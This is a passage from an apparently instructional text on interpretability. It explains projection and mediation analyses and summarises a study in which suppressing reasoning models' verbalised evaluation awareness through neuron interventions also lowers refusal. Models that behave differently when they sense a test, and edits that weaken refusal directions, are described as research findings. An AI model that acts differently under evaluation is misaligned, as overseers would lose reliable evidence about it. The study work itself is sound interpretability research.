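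The control failed because activations at that token vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, which makes even unrelated directions overlap. Reblitz-Richardson instead compared the refusal direction with one for moral judgment and found a cosine of 0.10. With random directions, 95% of cosines were below 0.41. The low value doesn't support Reblitz-Richardson's interpretation that the two decisions are actively separated, because two unrelated directions in 15 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.26 in absolute value. The result rules out a strong overlap but not a moderate one.

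### Mediation by projection

Projection can also help explain why an edit aimed at one concept changes another behaviour. The experimenter makes the edit twice, once in full and once with a chosen component held at its original value. The difference between the two outcomes is the part of the effect that passes through that component.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, used this design to study reasoning models, whose chain of thought before an answer sometimes includes a remark that the prompt looks like an evaluation. The researchers identified MLP neurons whose activity differed between such remarks and the surrounding text, and fixed each neuron's activity at its average for the surrounding text. In the main experiments, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses contained such remarks before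 the intervention, and at most 1.4% did when 5,000 neurons were fixed.

In QwQ-32B, fixing enough of these neurons also lowered refusal. This could be because the remarks were missing from the model's chain of thought, because its unspoken awareness of the test was weaker, or because the same neurons also write directly to the refusal direction.

To isolate the direct route, Feng and colleagues used nullspace projection on the change instead of the activation. Let o be the original output of an MLP, Δ the change caused by fixing the neurons, and r a refusal direction of length 1. The two versions of the edit are

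full edit: o + Δ

refusal component held fixed: o + Δ − (r·Δ)r

Both versions kept the remarks about testing rare, but the model refused more often under the second.

On 440 questions with three runs each, the direct route accounted for 48% to 57% of the drop in refusal, depending on how many neurons the researchers fixed. The missing remarks accounted for 4% to 10%, which was not clearly different from zero, and the remaining 39% to 47% came from weaker unspoken awareness or other internal changes. Fixing random neurons in the same layers had little effect. The missing remarks can't fully explain the drop, because refusal fell from 56.5% to 46.4% even on questions where the model made no such remark with or without the edit.

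These shares depend on the choice of r. When a single direction from layer 44 was used for the whole network, the direct route accounted for 35% of the fall in one reported case and 55% in the other. If refusal also depends on other directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found in other models, some of the neurons' direct influence is counted in the remainder. The projection also holds only the MLP outputs fixed, so later layers can still change the refusal component in response to the rest of the edit.

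Shares are also hard to interpret when two routes interact. Suppose a model refuses when its evidence is above 1.5. The evidence starts at 3, and an edit lowers it by 1 through each of two routes, so the model complies. Holding either route fixed leaves the evidence at 2, so the model refuses again and that route seems to account for the whole effect. If the experimenter holds only one route fixed and assigns the remainder to the other, the shares add up to 100%, but they depend on which route was held fixed.

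### Three patterns in an invented experiment

Suppose an experimenter tests grammatical number in three models that each get 92% of verbs right before any edit. Half the subjects are singular. The random control matches the concept edits in rank and size. The table shows the share of correct verbs after each edit.

| Model | Removal | Reflection | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54% | 51% | 53% |
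| B | 52% | 55% | 91% |
| C | 51% | 7% | 91% |

For model A, the experimenter can claim only that the edits changed behaviour. Random edits reduced performance just as much, so the drop could come from general damage. The model may still use number, and a smaller edit might show that it does.

For model B, the results show that the subspace affects the choice of verb, but not that opposite signs stand for singular and plural. If the reflected model answers "is" every time, the reference point is probably wrong, and a better one could produce a real reversal.

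The results for model C support the claim that the later layers respond to the sign of the components by choosing between singular and plural verbs, at least in sentences like those in the test, because general damage would not make 93% of the answers wrong. But the copying network also gave a perfect reversal along a direction it never used, so this result alone does not show that model C normally uses the subspace.

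To support the claim that the model normally uses the subspace to choose verb forms, the experimenter could replace each subject's number components with those from a real sentence whose subject has the opposite number, leaving out any part of the subspace that the later weights ignore. If the verbs still switch and the edited activations resemble natural ones, normal use of the subspace becomes the most likely explanation. The experimenter could then repeat the test with subjects such as "children" and "bus". If their components and the model's verbs follow number rather than spelling, it is reasonable to conclude that the subspace represents grammatical number.
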